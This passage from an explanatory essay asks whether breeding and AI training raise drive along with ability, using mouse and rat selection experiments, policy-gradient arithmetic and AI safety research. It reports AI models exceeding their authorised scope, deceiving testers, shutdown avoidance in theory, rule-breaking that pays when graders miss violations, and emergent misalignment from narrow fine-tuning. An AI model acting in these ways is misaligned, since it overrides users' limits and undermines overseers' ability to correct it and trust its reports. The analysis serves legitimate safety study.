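change in drive = *G*<sub>AD</sub>β<sub>A</sub> + *G*<sub>DD</sub>β<sub>D</sub>

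Suppose both traits have a standard deviation of 1, half of the variance in each is genetic in this sense, and their genetic covariance *G*<sub>AD</sub> is .2. If a breeder selects only on ability, with β<sub>A</sub> = 1 and β<sub>D</sub> = 0, ability rises by .5 and drive by .2. Drive rises even though the breeder didn't select for it, because some of the genes that increase ability also increase drive.

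Now suppose the genetic covariance between ability and drive is zero, but driven animals get higher scores. With β<sub>A</sub> = β<sub>D</sub> = 1, both traits rise by .5. Strictly speaking, this is no longer a correlated response, because selecting on the score also selects for drive directly, whether or not the breeder realises it.

Unless opposing influences cancel out, the near-zero correlations among people suggest that *G*<sub>AD</sub> is small in humans, so selecting people for pure ability would not make them much more driven. Selecting them for performance still would if drive helped them perform. So we need to know how much a given score depends on drive, which we cannot learn from the correlation between the two traits.

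### Rats bred to run a maze

A score intended to measure ability can depend heavily on drive. Starting in the 1920s, the psychologist Robert Tryon bred a "maze-bright" line of rats from those that made the fewest errors in a maze and a "maze-dull" line from those that made the most. The maze had 17 choice points, and a rat made an error by entering a blind alley. After seven generations, the two lines' error counts hardly overlapped, according to *Tryon's Rat Experiment*, an overview of the research.

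The experimenters' expectations seem unlikely to explain the large difference between Tryon's lines. In 1963 the psychologists Robert Rosenthal and Kermit Fode told students that some ordinary rats were maze-bright and others maze-dull. The supposedly bright rats did slightly better, but the difference was barely statistically significant and much smaller than the one between Tryon's lines. Tryon also used machinery to record his rats' performance, so nobody handled them during a run.

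In a follow-up published in 1949, the psychologist L. V. Searle examined whether the maze-bright rats were better at learning in general or only at the maze. Searle gave rats from both lines a range of other tests, and the maze-bright rats did not do better on all of them. They were keener than the maze-dull rats on food, which was the reward in Tryon's maze, but less keen to escape from water. The maze-dull rats were more afraid of the mechanical parts of the apparatus. Searle concluded that the lines differed in motivation and emotion, and found no evidence of a difference in learning capacity itself.

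*Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) describes another test that failed to separate the maze-bright and maze-dull lines. In the 1940s, Edward Tolman and colleagues taught 56 of Tryon's rats an indirect route to food, then blocked it and offered them many new paths, one of which led almost straight to where the food had been. Of the 53 rats whose choices counted, 19 took this shortcut, and roughly equal numbers of them came from each line. This is only weak evidence that the lines were equally intelligent, because the test is doubtful. Rats, monkeys or people took the shortcut more often than chance in only 17% of the 47 such experiments that Duvelle and Grieves reviewed.

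Tryon's original maze is also an odd measure of intelligence. Duvelle and Grieves point out that a rat could get through it by memorising left and right turns, or perhaps by following the smell of earlier rats. Tryon was sometimes careful to describe maze performance without calling it intelligence. One example in his advice on studying individual differences was "blind-alley entrances in a given 10-unit T-maze during 30 trials" (Tryon, 1942).

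Differences between bright and dull lines can also depend on how the rats grow up. Cooper and Zubek (1958), in *Effects of enriched and restricted early environments on the learning ability*, raised rats from a bright and a dull line either in cages with company and many objects to explore or in restricted surroundings. The two lines learned equally well in the first setting and equally badly in the second. The gap created by selection appeared only under conditions like those the breeders had used to measure it.

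If Searle was right, breeding for a learning score mostly changed what the rats wanted and feared. The bright rats were not more driven in general, since they were less motivated to get out of water. The maze offered food, so selection favoured rats that would work for food. In the High Runner experiment, selection also strengthened the drive that raised the score.

### Mice bred to solve a puzzle

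A more recent experiment at Moscow State University used a task that requires less learning and more understanding. Perepelkina and Poletaeva (2022), in *Selection of Mice for Object Permanence Cognitive Task Solution*, put mice in a brightly lit box with an underpass to a dark compartment, where mice prefer to be. The researchers first left the underpass open, then covered it with wood shavings, and then twice blocked it with a plug that a mouse could pull out with its teeth or push aside. To solve the task, a mouse had to realise that the underpass still existed after it was hidden.

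Researchers bred a "plus" line from mice that removed a plug within 60 to 90 seconds both times they were tested, and a "minus" line from mice that failed to do so within four minutes both times. After five generations, the share of mice that solved the task had risen from its first-generation level in the plus line and fallen in the minus line.

But mice in both lines tried to move the plug, touching it with their paws and muzzles. Perepelkina and Poletaeva infer that the minus mice also knew the underpass was there but were less effective at opening it. They suggest that the lines differ in executive function, which they describe as the ability, and perhaps the persistence, to reach a solution. Body weight did not explain the difference.

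The lines also differed in fearfulness. Plus mice entered the dark compartment faster even when the underpass was open and there was no problem to solve. When the researchers offered hungry mice a new food, cheese, in an unfamiliar arena, the plus mice ate more. In the fifth generation, the plus mice froze 1.5 times on average during this test, compared with 6.7 times for minus mice and 5.2 times for unselected mice. A mouse that freezes in a strange place will probably make little progress in removing a plug, even if it understands the problem well.

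This experiment is weaker evidence than the High Runner one because it had only one line in each direction, and two small lines can drift apart by chance in traits unrelated to the task. The High Runner experiment has four selected lines and four controls, so a consistent difference between the two groups is unlikely to be due to chance. Still, the results from Moscow fit those from Tryon's rats. Animals can fail a cognitive test because they are afraid or give up, and selection on the test will then change fear and persistence along with any change in understanding.

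### A negative correlation in a driven population

Selecting animals for performance can raise both ability and drive while making the two negatively correlated among the animals selected. Suppose ability and drive are unrelated in a large population, and each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An animal's performance is the sum of the two, and a breeder keeps the 10% that perform best.

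The sum of ability and drive has a variance of 2, so its standard deviation is about 1.41. The top tenth of a bell curve averages 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, which is 2.48 points here. Ability and drive contribute equally to the sum, so the animals the breeder keeps average 1.24 points higher on each.

To find the correlation between the two traits in this group, compare the sum with the difference between ability and drive. Selection leaves the variance of the difference at 2, because the difference is unrelated to the sum. But the animals that remain all have high sums, and the variance of the sum shrinks to about .34. Since ability and drive still vary equally, their correlation is

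*r* = (variance of sum − variance of difference) / (variance of sum + variance of difference) = (.34 − 2) / (.34 + 2) ≈ -.71

Ability and drive are unrelated in the original population, and the animals that the breeder kept are well above its average in both. Among the animals kept, though, the ablest are usually the least driven. The breeder chose them for their total score, as the employer chose job applicants, so an animal weak in one trait had to be strong in the other. Somebody who studied only these animals might wrongly conclude that ability suppresses drive. If the breeder had selected for drive alone, the correlation would have stayed at zero.

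The correlation partly recovers in the next generation, as mating reshuffles the genes. If both traits were entirely heritable and depended on very many genes with small effects, the correlation among the offspring would be about -.26, and their average on each trait would still be 1.24 points above that of the original population. After ten such generations, both averages would be about 9.5 points higher, while the correlation among newborn animals would be only about -.29. No real breeding line could improve this much, but the example shows how little we can infer about the levels of two traits from the correlation between them. Almost every animal in the tenth generation would be more driven than any of the founders, yet a study of that generation alone would find only that abler animals were slightly less driven.

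Something similar happened in the High Runner mice. Hiramatsu, Careau and Garland (2024), in *Can a Hybrid Line Break a Selection Limit on Behavioral Evolution*, estimated the genetic correlation between how fast mice run and how long they run each day. In the founding population it was .49, but the estimate was so uncertain that the true value could have been zero. After 68 generations of selection and about ten more during the study, it was -.86 in one High Runner line and -.58 in a hybrid of two lines. Speed and duration are imperfect stand-ins for ability and drive, because a keen mouse may run both faster and longer. But total distance depends on speed and duration, just as performance in the example depends on ability and drive. The correlations do not reflect the threefold increase in running, since the researchers compared each mouse only with others of its own line and generation.

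Many generations of selection can also make a negative correlation last. Gene variants that improve both speed and duration spread until every mouse has them, after which they no longer cause differences between mice. The variants that still differ between mice tend to improve one trait and reduce the other. This could be why the lines stopped improving. Hiramatsu and colleagues tried to restart progress by crossing two lines, hoping each had kept useful variants that the other had lost. The hybrids at first ran further than the average of the two lines, but they lost this advantage after nine more generations of selection.

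Selection could therefore have raised both ability and drive in people, even though the correlation between them is near zero. Comparisons among released AI models may have the same problem, because developers usually release models that perform well, leaving out those that are weak in every respect.

### Breeding starts with animals that have drives

Mice already liked running before anyone bred the High Runner lines for it. Ordinary laboratory rats and mice run five to six kilometres a day if they have a wheel. The experiment strengthened a drive that natural selection had already produced, so it provides no evidence that selection for performance could create a drive in a mind that had none. In the breeder's equation, selection can't change drive if *G*<sub>DD</sub>, the heritable variation in drive, is zero, however much more drive would help an animal to score.

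A breeder can only choose among the animals that are born, whereas developers adjust a model's parameters directly. Training might therefore produce a disposition that was absent at the start, and no breeding experiment can show whether it does. The plateau in the High Runner lines is also poor evidence that drive in AI systems would level off, because it may result from a physical trade-off between speed and endurance in mice.

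Animals also have more ways than language models to fail a test because they lack motivation. A rat can ignore the food at the end of a maze, and a mouse can sit beside its wheel all night, so nearly any animal's score depends partly on its willingness to take part. A language model answers whenever somebody asks a question, so drive may have little effect on its score when it is trained on short questions. Drive can matter more in reinforcement learning on long tasks, where a model can fail by stopping too early.

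## How AI training shapes ability and goal pursuit

Whether training makes a model driven depends on what earns it credit, which changes from one stage of training to the next.

### What each stage rewards

In pretraining, the model gives every possible next word a probability, and the adjustments to its parameters reduce a penalty, which for each word is

loss = −log *P*(next word | text so far)

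With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 if the model gave the right word a probability of 50%, and 3.0 if the probability was 5%.

Much of the text used in pretraining is about people who want things, so a model needs some understanding of goals to predict it well. If a story begins with a woman locked out of her house, the model can predict better if it works out that she wants to get in and may try the back door. But it gets as much credit for predicting "she gave up" as for predicting "she tried the window", if that is how the story continues. Its prediction also can't change the story, which was written before training began. Pretraining therefore rewards a model for knowing how persistent people behave, but not for being persistent itself, although it may still pick up driven habits from the people whose writing it learns to predict.

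Fine-tuning on expert answers also rewards imitation. The model learns to write answers that show as much persistence as the experts' did, whether the experts worked patiently through difficulties or gave up early.

In reinforcement learning, the model's actions affect what happens next. A model repairing a large program, for example, has to choose repeatedly whether to carry on, change its approach, ask for help or stop. Often only the final result earns a reward.

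### One signal for skill and persistence

The basic method of reinforcement learning for language models is the policy gradient. A policy gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. After the model has attempted a task, its parameters θ change by

Δθ = α × (*R* − *b*) × Σ<sub>*t*</sub> ∇<sub>θ</sub> log π<sub>θ</sub>(*a*<sub>*t*</sub> | *s*<sub>*t*</sub>)

Here *R* is the reward for the attempt, *b* is a baseline, such as the average reward for similar attempts, and the step size α controls how large the change is. At step *t*, the model was in situation *s*<sub>*t*</sub> and took action *a*<sub>*t*</sub>, to which it had given the probability π<sub>θ</sub>(*a*<sub>*t*</sub> | *s*<sub>*t*</sub>). The symbol ∇<sub>θ</sub> stands for the direction in which to move the parameters to make that action more likely. All the actions in an attempt therefore become more likely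 if its reward was above the baseline, and less likely if it was below. Developers use more refined versions of the same principle.

Suppose a model has to fix a bug and earns a reward of 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it doesn't. The baseline is .5. The model's first fix fails, so it reads the error message, decides to try again and writes a second fix, which passes. The factor *R* − *b* is now .5, and it applies equally to writing the correct fix, which took skill, and to deciding to try again, which took persistence. (It also applies to the failed first fix, but this mistake averages out, because the same bad fix also appears in attempts that end badly.)

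We can follow the decision to try again more closely. Say the model does so after 60% of failed tests, and a single parameter controls this choice. With a step size of 1, the successful attempt raises the figure to about 65%. If the model had stopped and earned nothing, the update would have made stopping less likely, and the figure would have risen to about 67%. Only an unsuccessful retry would have lowered it, to about 55%. If *q* is the probability of trying again, the parameter changes on average by

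α × *q*(1 − *q*) × (average reward after trying again − average reward after stopping)

If stopping earns no reward and trying again sometimes does, trying again has the higher expected reward. Training then makes the model more persistent, even if nobody set out to reward persistence.

How much persistence helps depends on how hard the task is. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the model tries again after a failure with probability *q*, it eventually finishes the task with probability

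*p* / (1 − *q*(1 − *p*))

Training on hard tasks can reward persistence at least as much as skill. If only 5% of attempts at a task succeed, a model with a 10% chance of giving up after each failure will finish it 34% of the time. Doubling the model's skill, so that 10% of attempts succeed, raises this to 53%. Keeping its skill the same but cutting its chance of giving up to 1% raises it to 84%. On an easy task, where 95% of attempts succeed, the same increase in persistence would make almost no difference. These figures assume that attempts are independent. Real attempts aren't, and a model that keeps repeating the same mistake gains nothing from trying again.

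Training can therefore be the unspecified common cause of ability and drive in the causal diagram. More reinforcement learning on long tasks would tend to increase both, while more pretraining would mainly increase ability. The correlation across models then depends on how developers combine these two kinds of training, which no correlation among people can reveal.

### Where training differs from evolution

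Evolution also strengthens whatever helps performance, but it does so by changing genes. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) argues that this difference makes evolution a bad guide to AI. The "sharp left turn" is a feared moment when an AI system's capabilities increase suddenly and the methods that kept it safe stop working. People who expect one often point to humans, whose abilities grew very quickly on an evolutionary timescale.

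According to Pope, that explosion happened because human culture began to pass on some of what individuals learned. Evolution adjusts a genome, which builds a brain, and the brain then learns for itself. At two updates per second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, and in most species death erases everything it learned. Even if human culture preserved only a ten-thousandth of that learning, it would advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. Pope argues that AI developers have no similar loss to eliminate, because they put most of their computing power into one large training run that changes the model directly.

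This part of Pope's argument is about how quickly capability grows and has little bearing on drive. His other main point, which does matter for drive, is that evolution could only supply things like hunger and pain and leave the rest to learning, whereas training directly changes the parameters that produce an action. Pope expects that training a model to do something in one situation will mainly make it do similar things in similar situations. He finds this reassuring, and it is if the model has learned to be considerate. But a model that has learned to try again after a failed test should, by the same principle, also persist in other tasks, without any inherited hunger or fear.

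Reinforcement learning on long tasks makes Pope's contrast less sharp than it was in 2023. During such a task, a model learns from error messages and its own notes while its parameters stay fixed, and the reward may come only at the end. This somewhat resembles a brain learning during a lifetime, with natural selection acting afterwards. But the resemblance is limited because a model takes far fewer than a billion steps between updates, and developers can also reward or penalise intermediate steps.

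There is also disagreement about what selection acts on. A common argument is that evolution optimised humans to spread their genes, yet people use contraception, so an AI trained for one goal may well end up pursuing another. An objection is that natural selection never had one fixed target. Birds in England caught more dark peppered moths than light ones, then more light ones after soot blackened the moths' surroundings, and more dark ones again when the air became cleaner. Fitness is a measure of how strongly selection favours a trait at a given time, not a trait that selection could build in. Where selection did consistently favour a motive, such as caring for one's children, most people still have it.

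If that is right, a model that always earns reward for the same thing should be more likely to keep pursuing it than people are to maximise their number of descendants. This supports the same prediction about drive as Pope's principle, that a model consistently rewarded for finishing tasks should tend to finish them. It is less helpful for predicting exactly what the model will pursue, because when the tests are good, repairing a program and getting it to pass the tests earn the same reward.

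| Difference | Evolution | Training a language model | What it mainly affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Genes, which build a brain that then learns | The parameters that produce the behaviour | Drive and capability |
| What carries over from one step to the next | Genes and, in humans, some culture | Almost everything learned so far | How fast capability grows |
| What counts as success | Varies with the environment | Developers decide, and can keep it constant | Which goals the system pursues |
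| Need to stay alive | Always present | Absent | Drive, especially self-preservation |
| Starting point for selection or reward | Animals that already have drives | A model that predicts human text | Drive |

### Driven behaviour as a by-product

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, argue that developers will make AI systems driven whether or not they mean to. *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, a supplement to their book on the subject, uses curing diseases as an example. An AI system might need only a few good guesses about drugs to cure Alzheimer's. To cure ageing, it would probably have to notice what it didn't know, run its own experiments and keep going when they failed. Companies want systems that can solve such problems, they argue, so companies will train for success at them, and "the 'driven' behavior comes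 automatically." As an early sign, Yudkowsky and Soares cite a security exercise in which OpenAI's o1, a model trained on general puzzles rather than hacking, worked around a limit.

They also argue from human evolution that prehistoric people who kept looking for a sharper axe or a hot meal did better than those who sat watching the water, so such desires became common. On its own, this evidence would be open to all the doubts about extrapolating from evolved minds. But hard goals also need repeated effort in reinforcement learning, as the example of the failed test shows, so the human evidence illustrates a conclusion that one can also reach without it.

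The market may strengthen this effect. Most buyers want a system that finishes the work, and a company would rather sell one general model than a separate one for each trade. So developers train a model on many kinds of task. Checking one's work and trying again help with nearly all of these tasks, unlike knowledge of French tax law, which helps with few. Training therefore rewards these habits in the widest range of situations, which makes them especially likely to carry over to new ones.

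Yudkowsky and Soares expect driven systems to end up with priorities that nobody intended. They point out that a desire can be useful without matching the purpose it serves. Evolution, for example, gave people a desire for hot meals rather than a single desire for descendants from which all their other desires derive. The worry is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from persistence alone, because a model could work persistently on whatever its user asks without having a project of its own.

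### Goals that fit the training record

Several goals can explain the same good behaviour in training. In the video game CoinRun, an agent learned to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, use this ambiguity to extend Turner and colleagues' theorem about agents that prefer to stay on. Turner and colleagues counted every way of assigning rewards to states, but Krakovna and Kramar count only those under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. They then place the agent in a new situation, from which it cannot return to any state it visited in training, and let it choose between shutting down and carrying on.

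Since the agent never visited these new states in training, we can swap their rewards without contradicting anything it did there. Suppose one possible goal assigns 20 to being shut down and 1 to each moment spent in a certain room, and that rewards lose a tenth of their value with each step of delay. Staying in the room for ever is worth 1 + .9 + .81 + … = 10, so the agent prefers the single reward of 20 for shutting down. If we swap the two rewards, staying is worth 200 and shutting down is worth 1. Every goal that favours shutdown therefore has a counterpart that favours staying on. If there are *n* such rooms, it has *n* counterparts, so at least

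*n* / (*n* + 1)

of the goals that fit the training record lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With nine rooms, that is at least 90%.

Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions behind this result. The agent learns a goal in training, and each goal that fits the training record is equally likely. There are finitely many states and actions, and no state has a negative reward. The agent cares enough about the future, and it cannot get from the new situation back to the states it visited in training.

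The assumption that all goals that fit the training are equally likely matters most, and Thorstad's objection to the original theorem also applies to it. Training may strongly favour some of these goals, perhaps simpler ones or those common in human writing. The assumption about negative rewards also matters, because an agent that gets a negative reward for every further step may prefer to stop. Developers can also include shutdown in training, so that it is no longer a new situation.

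Like the original theorem, this one assumes an agent that always acts on its best plan, so it can't show whether training produces drive. But it gives a good reason not to trust an agent in unfamiliar situations just because it behaved well in training.

### Intelligence without goals of its own

In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposes that an agent can borrow intelligence, much as it can borrow physical strength. Olga Liashchuk can carry a 300-kilogram yoke 24 metres in under 20 seconds. Barak cannot, but he could move more than she can with a forklift, which has no desire to lift anything. A language model might be similar, because nearly all the computing power that goes into it improves its ability to continue text, and many problems can be written as questions that the right continuation answers.

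Barak still thinks dangerous agents are possible, because fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or even an instruction can turn a model into one. But if the agent owes most of its intelligence to a model that others can use too, he thinks a world of many competing agents is more likely than one that a single agent dominates.

The comparison is convincing for models that have only been pretrained, and it explains how a system could become very capable without becoming driven. It is less helpful for models that have since learned to carry out long tasks. The amount of computing used in a stage of training is also a poor measure of its influence on behaviour, because a stage that uses little computing can still have a large effect.

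Yoshua Bengio wants to deliberately separate intelligence from agency in AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, in which one part would produce theories that explain the available data and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system would help human scientists choose experiments. It could also act as a guardrail for an AI agent by estimating how likely a planned action is to cause harm and blocking it if the risk is too high.

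Bengio and colleagues suggest several ways to keep an AI system from developing goals. Its training would depend on how well it explains data and never on what happens in the world after it answers. It would also answer some questions about an imaginary world in which it does not exist. An ordinary election forecast could influence voters and so cause the predicted result, but influencing voters would not make a forecast about a world without the system more accurate. They expect more computing power to make the system safer, since its training objective has a single best solution and the added power brings the system closer to it.

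Scientist AI is a research plan, so it is evidence that capability and drive can be separated in principle. A system like this, which only answers questions, could suggest an experiment, but someone else would have to spend three weeks getting it to work. The market's demand for agents comes from the need for this kind of work.

### Can a filter supply the judgment?

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that using a separate system to check a powerful agent's work cannot always succeed. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient filter can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones for some language models. In some cases, no efficient filter can recognise harmful answers either, even if it has more computing power than the model. They conclude that a system's judgment about harm cannot be left to something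 outside it.

Ball and colleagues apply this to the use of Scientist AI as a guardrail. Bengio and colleagues accept that a guardrail must be as intelligent as the agent it oversees, and Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would still use the untrusted agent. One possible answer is that the guardrail doesn't act, so the agent is still needed for that. Ball and colleagues also argue that carrying out an action may sometimes be the only way to find out how harmful it is, so good judgment would itself require some agency.

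Their paper does not show that intelligence brings drive, despite its title. "Judgment" here means distinguishing harmful requests and answers from harmless ones, which a system could do well or badly with any amount of drive. The theorems show that some models would defeat any filter meant to make this distinction, but Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models they construct behave in contrived ways. A filter could still catch most of the harm that ordinary models do. The theorems also don't cover changes to the model itself, so they leave open whether developers can train a capable model to stop when it should.

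### Paying a model to stop

Training makes a model more likely to try again after a failure only if trying again brings more reward, on average, than stopping. Suppose developers give a reward of 1 for finishing a task, 0 for failing, and 0.3 for an honest report that the model cannot finish. The model should then learn to continue when its chance of success is above 30% and to stop when it is below. Rewards for asking a question at the right moment would work in a similar way.

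It is difficult to decide how much to reward a model for stopping and reporting that a task is impossible. If the reward is too high, the model stops on tasks it could have learned to do, so it gets less practice and becomes less persistent. It can also learn to claim that tedious tasks are impossible, unless the grader can tell the difference.

Training can make a model more skilled without teaching it to exceed its permitted scope, but only to the extent that developers can see what the model did. Suppose a task is impossible within the rules, but breaking them always gets it done and earns a reward of 1. A detected violation subtracts 2, and an honest report of failure earns 0.3. If graders detect fewer than 35% of violations, breaking the rules earns more on average than reporting failure, so training will teach the model to break them despite the penalty.

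Part of an agent's drive may also lie outside the model. *Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026) points out that developers surround a model with software that sets its objective, checks its results and controls when it tries again or stops. Changing one line of this software could turn an agent that gives up after one failure into one that tries a hundred times, without affecting the model's intelligence.

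Shkolnikov also tested whether something like drive can arise without intelligence. Each simulated bacterium was steered by a controller with at most a few adjustable numbers, or twenty in the versions with senses. Controllers lasted longer near food, and whenever one expired, a mutated copy of a survivor replaced it. No controller received a reward or an instruction to find food. In a version where the food moved and the general guidance towards it was out of date, the share of time spent near food rose from 3% to between 68% and 86%. In an easier version, selection produced a constant backward push that kept the body near the food without using its senses, which Shkolnikov had not intended.

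This result comes from selection in a toy world, which is closer to evolution than to language model training, and steering towards food is a very minimal drive. But the result fits the biological evidence that drive needs very little intelligence.

### Selection between AI products

Even if each developer can choose how driven to make a model, competition may decide which models spread. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that natural selection will favour selfish AI systems, meaning ones that pursue their own interests with little regard for humans. He bases this claim on three conditions that he thinks AI systems meet: they vary, new versions keep many features of old ones, and some versions get copied more than others.

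Hendrycks imagines one company telling its AI agent never to break the law and another telling its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it earns more, and rivals copy it. Agents that gain influence or avoid being switched off do better still. Some developers may build considerate systems, but others will build less considerate ones that outcompete them. Because new versions of AI systems can follow each other quickly, this selection could happen much faster than it does in animals.

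Boudry and Friederich accept in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI systems may meet the minimal conditions for natural selection, but reply that dog breeding does too. Many dogs are meek and obedient because breeders killed aggressive animals or did not let them breed. The important difference is whether selection is blind or directed by someone with foresight. An animal is domesticated, by a common definition, if people control its reproduction, and people still decide which AI systems to develop, copy and release.

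Boudry and Friederich also doubt that competition necessarily makes a technology more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines they don't trust. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures and contributed to the company's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate, since it has many more uses than an aeroplane and its developers understand it less well. But breeders' selection was not blind, even though they did not understand genes either.

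Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that natural selection could make AI systems selfish, but only if the systems began to copy themselves and compete for resources without human control. Such systems would "go feral" like escaped animals. They also note that domesticated AI systems are not necessarily safe, because people have bred dogs to fight and could develop AI systems to kill.

Their reply seems right about selfishness, at least while people remain in control, but domestication is less reassuring about drive. People have bred some dogs to sit on laps and others to herd sheep or pull sledges all day, and selection for performance made the High Runner mice keener to run. Customers who pay for finished work will favour AI systems that resemble sheepdogs, and such systems could be both obedient and very driven.

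The strength of the comparison with airlines depends on what customers can see. Plane crashes make the news, so a dangerous airline loses passengers. But when an AI agent exceeds its permissions unnoticed, the company using it may see only that the work got done early. Customers would then favour agents that exceed their permissions, much as training does when graders miss too many violations.

### OpenAI's choices in September 2026

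OpenAI released two very different sets of test results for successive models within a month. The first was for GPT-6 Astra. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older and less capable model, did so 48% of the time when it ran without the safeguards OpenAI adds for customers. GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra caused unintended outcomes 89% less often than GPT-5.6 Sol in a separate test of office work on a computer, where the risks included deleting data and sharing confidential information.

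These results are good evidence that a model can become more capable and also better at staying within its limits. OpenAI attributes its progress to changes throughout training, from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. This supports LeCun's claim that engineers can give AI systems suitable drives. But a model that stays within its limits can still have a strong drive. GPT-6 Astra may have tried as hard as its predecessor while using only permitted means.

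Its planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected a major improvement, especially at working without human help. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. According to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back for directions.

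A model meant to need less help went too far without asking for help, as Yudkowsky and Soares would predict from training for success on long tasks. We can't establish from one model that this training was the cause, and the deception may have had other origins. But the two cases suggest that developers can change how far a model goes in pursuing a task, and that getting this right in one model doesn't guarantee getting it right in the next.

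OpenAI acted like a breeder with foresight when it gave up a planned October release because of how the model behaved. This supports Boudry and Friederich over Hendrycks, though it is only one decision by one company. The decision depended on the model misbehaving during the tests, so a model that stayed within its limits only when it recognised a test would have had a better chance of release.

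## Human traits learned from human text

Learning from human text, as well as training on tasks, could make a language model driven. People constantly describe each other in that text, and their descriptions contain patterns about which traits go together. If clever characters are usually ambitious in the text, a model that plays a clever character may make that character ambitious too. AI could then show a correlation found in humans without any shared evolution. But the model would learn the correlation that people describe, which can differ from the one that psychologists measure.

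### From text to character

Pretraining rewards a model for working out what people in a text are like, as well as what they want. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents, and notes that inferring this persona can make the speaker's next words easier to predict.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) bases an account of AI assistants on this idea. A model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. A chatbot user is then dealing with something roughly like a character in a story, and Marks and colleagues recommend thinking about its psychology in human terms. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* raises the concern that if the Assistant is a patchwork of many speakers, it inherits whatever values the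 pieces contain, including some that nobody intended. Heylighen, who denies that language models have drives of their own, also thinks they absorb human values from text.

If this account is right, training that changes one of the Assistant's traits should change others that go with it in human writing.

### Narrow training, broad changes

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer containing a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. This effect, in which narrow training makes a model broadly harmful, is called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues did not find it in models trained on secure code, or on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes.

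The persona account explains both the effect and the controls. Treat the model as weighing up which character wrote the answers it has to imitate:

*P*(character | answers) ∝ *P*(character) × *P*(answer 1 | character) × *P*(answer 2 | character) × …

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the Assistant starts with a 99% chance of being well-meaning and a 1% chance of being malicious. A well-meaning programmer accidentally leaves a flaw in a quarter of answers, and a malicious one leaves a flaw in half. Each flawed answer doubles the odds of malice, and after seven of them the chance of malice is 56%. But if a teacher asks for flawed code to show a class, both programmers would supply it, so the odds stay where they were. Training does not carry out this calculation exactly. Anthropic's *persona selection model* compares these two cases to a child who learns to bully and one who learns to play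 a bully in a school play.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI with other kinds of bad answers. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong advice. Wrong advice in any field made the model broadly misaligned, and correct advice did not. For example, after training on bad car advice, the model suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money.

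Loss of safety training is unlikely to fully explain why fine-tuning can make a model misaligned, though *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes this explanation. Wang and colleagues found about as much misalignment when they fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and so had little safety training to lose.

The effect also occurs in smaller, openly available models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned four such models on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, then asked eight open-ended questions 30 times each. Between 17% and 35% of the answers were misaligned, compared with at most 0.42% after training on good advice from the same field.

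Both groups also looked inside the models for features, which are patterns of internal activity that tend to correspond to a recognisable concept. Wang and colleagues named the feature with the most control over misalignment in GPT-4o "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it is most active when morally questionable characters speak. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Vetter and colleagues raised the share of misaligned answers in one model from almost nothing to 62% by strengthening a single feature, while randomly chosen features had almost no effect.

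Most of the features that caused misalignment in Vetter and colleagues' models shared a theme of pursuing power and control and treating ethics as an obstacle. The researchers labelled one feature "Machiavellian Strategist". So a model that learns to give bad medical advice can also learn to talk about power, presumably because villains in text tend to be both malicious and power-hungry. This is evidence about power-seeking, mostly in what models say. None of these experiments measured whether the misaligned models worked harder at their tasks, so they show little about drive.

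### Do the traits move as one?

The spread of a trait from one topic to another can be surprisingly regular. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe medical or sports advice and measured how often they then gave unsafe advice on other topics. Across many training settings, the two rates followed a line:

Φ<sup>−1</sup>(rate on the new topic) ≈ α + β × Φ<sup>−1</sup>(rate on the training topic)

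Here Φ<sup>−1</sup> turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. The slope β measures how strongly the behaviour carries over. For medical advice and do-it-yourself advice, one line fitted all five models closely (*R*² = .97, where 1 would be a perfect fit). Predictions were less accurate for a model that Mukherjee and colleagues had left out of the fit, with a median *R*² of .67 for unsafe advice.

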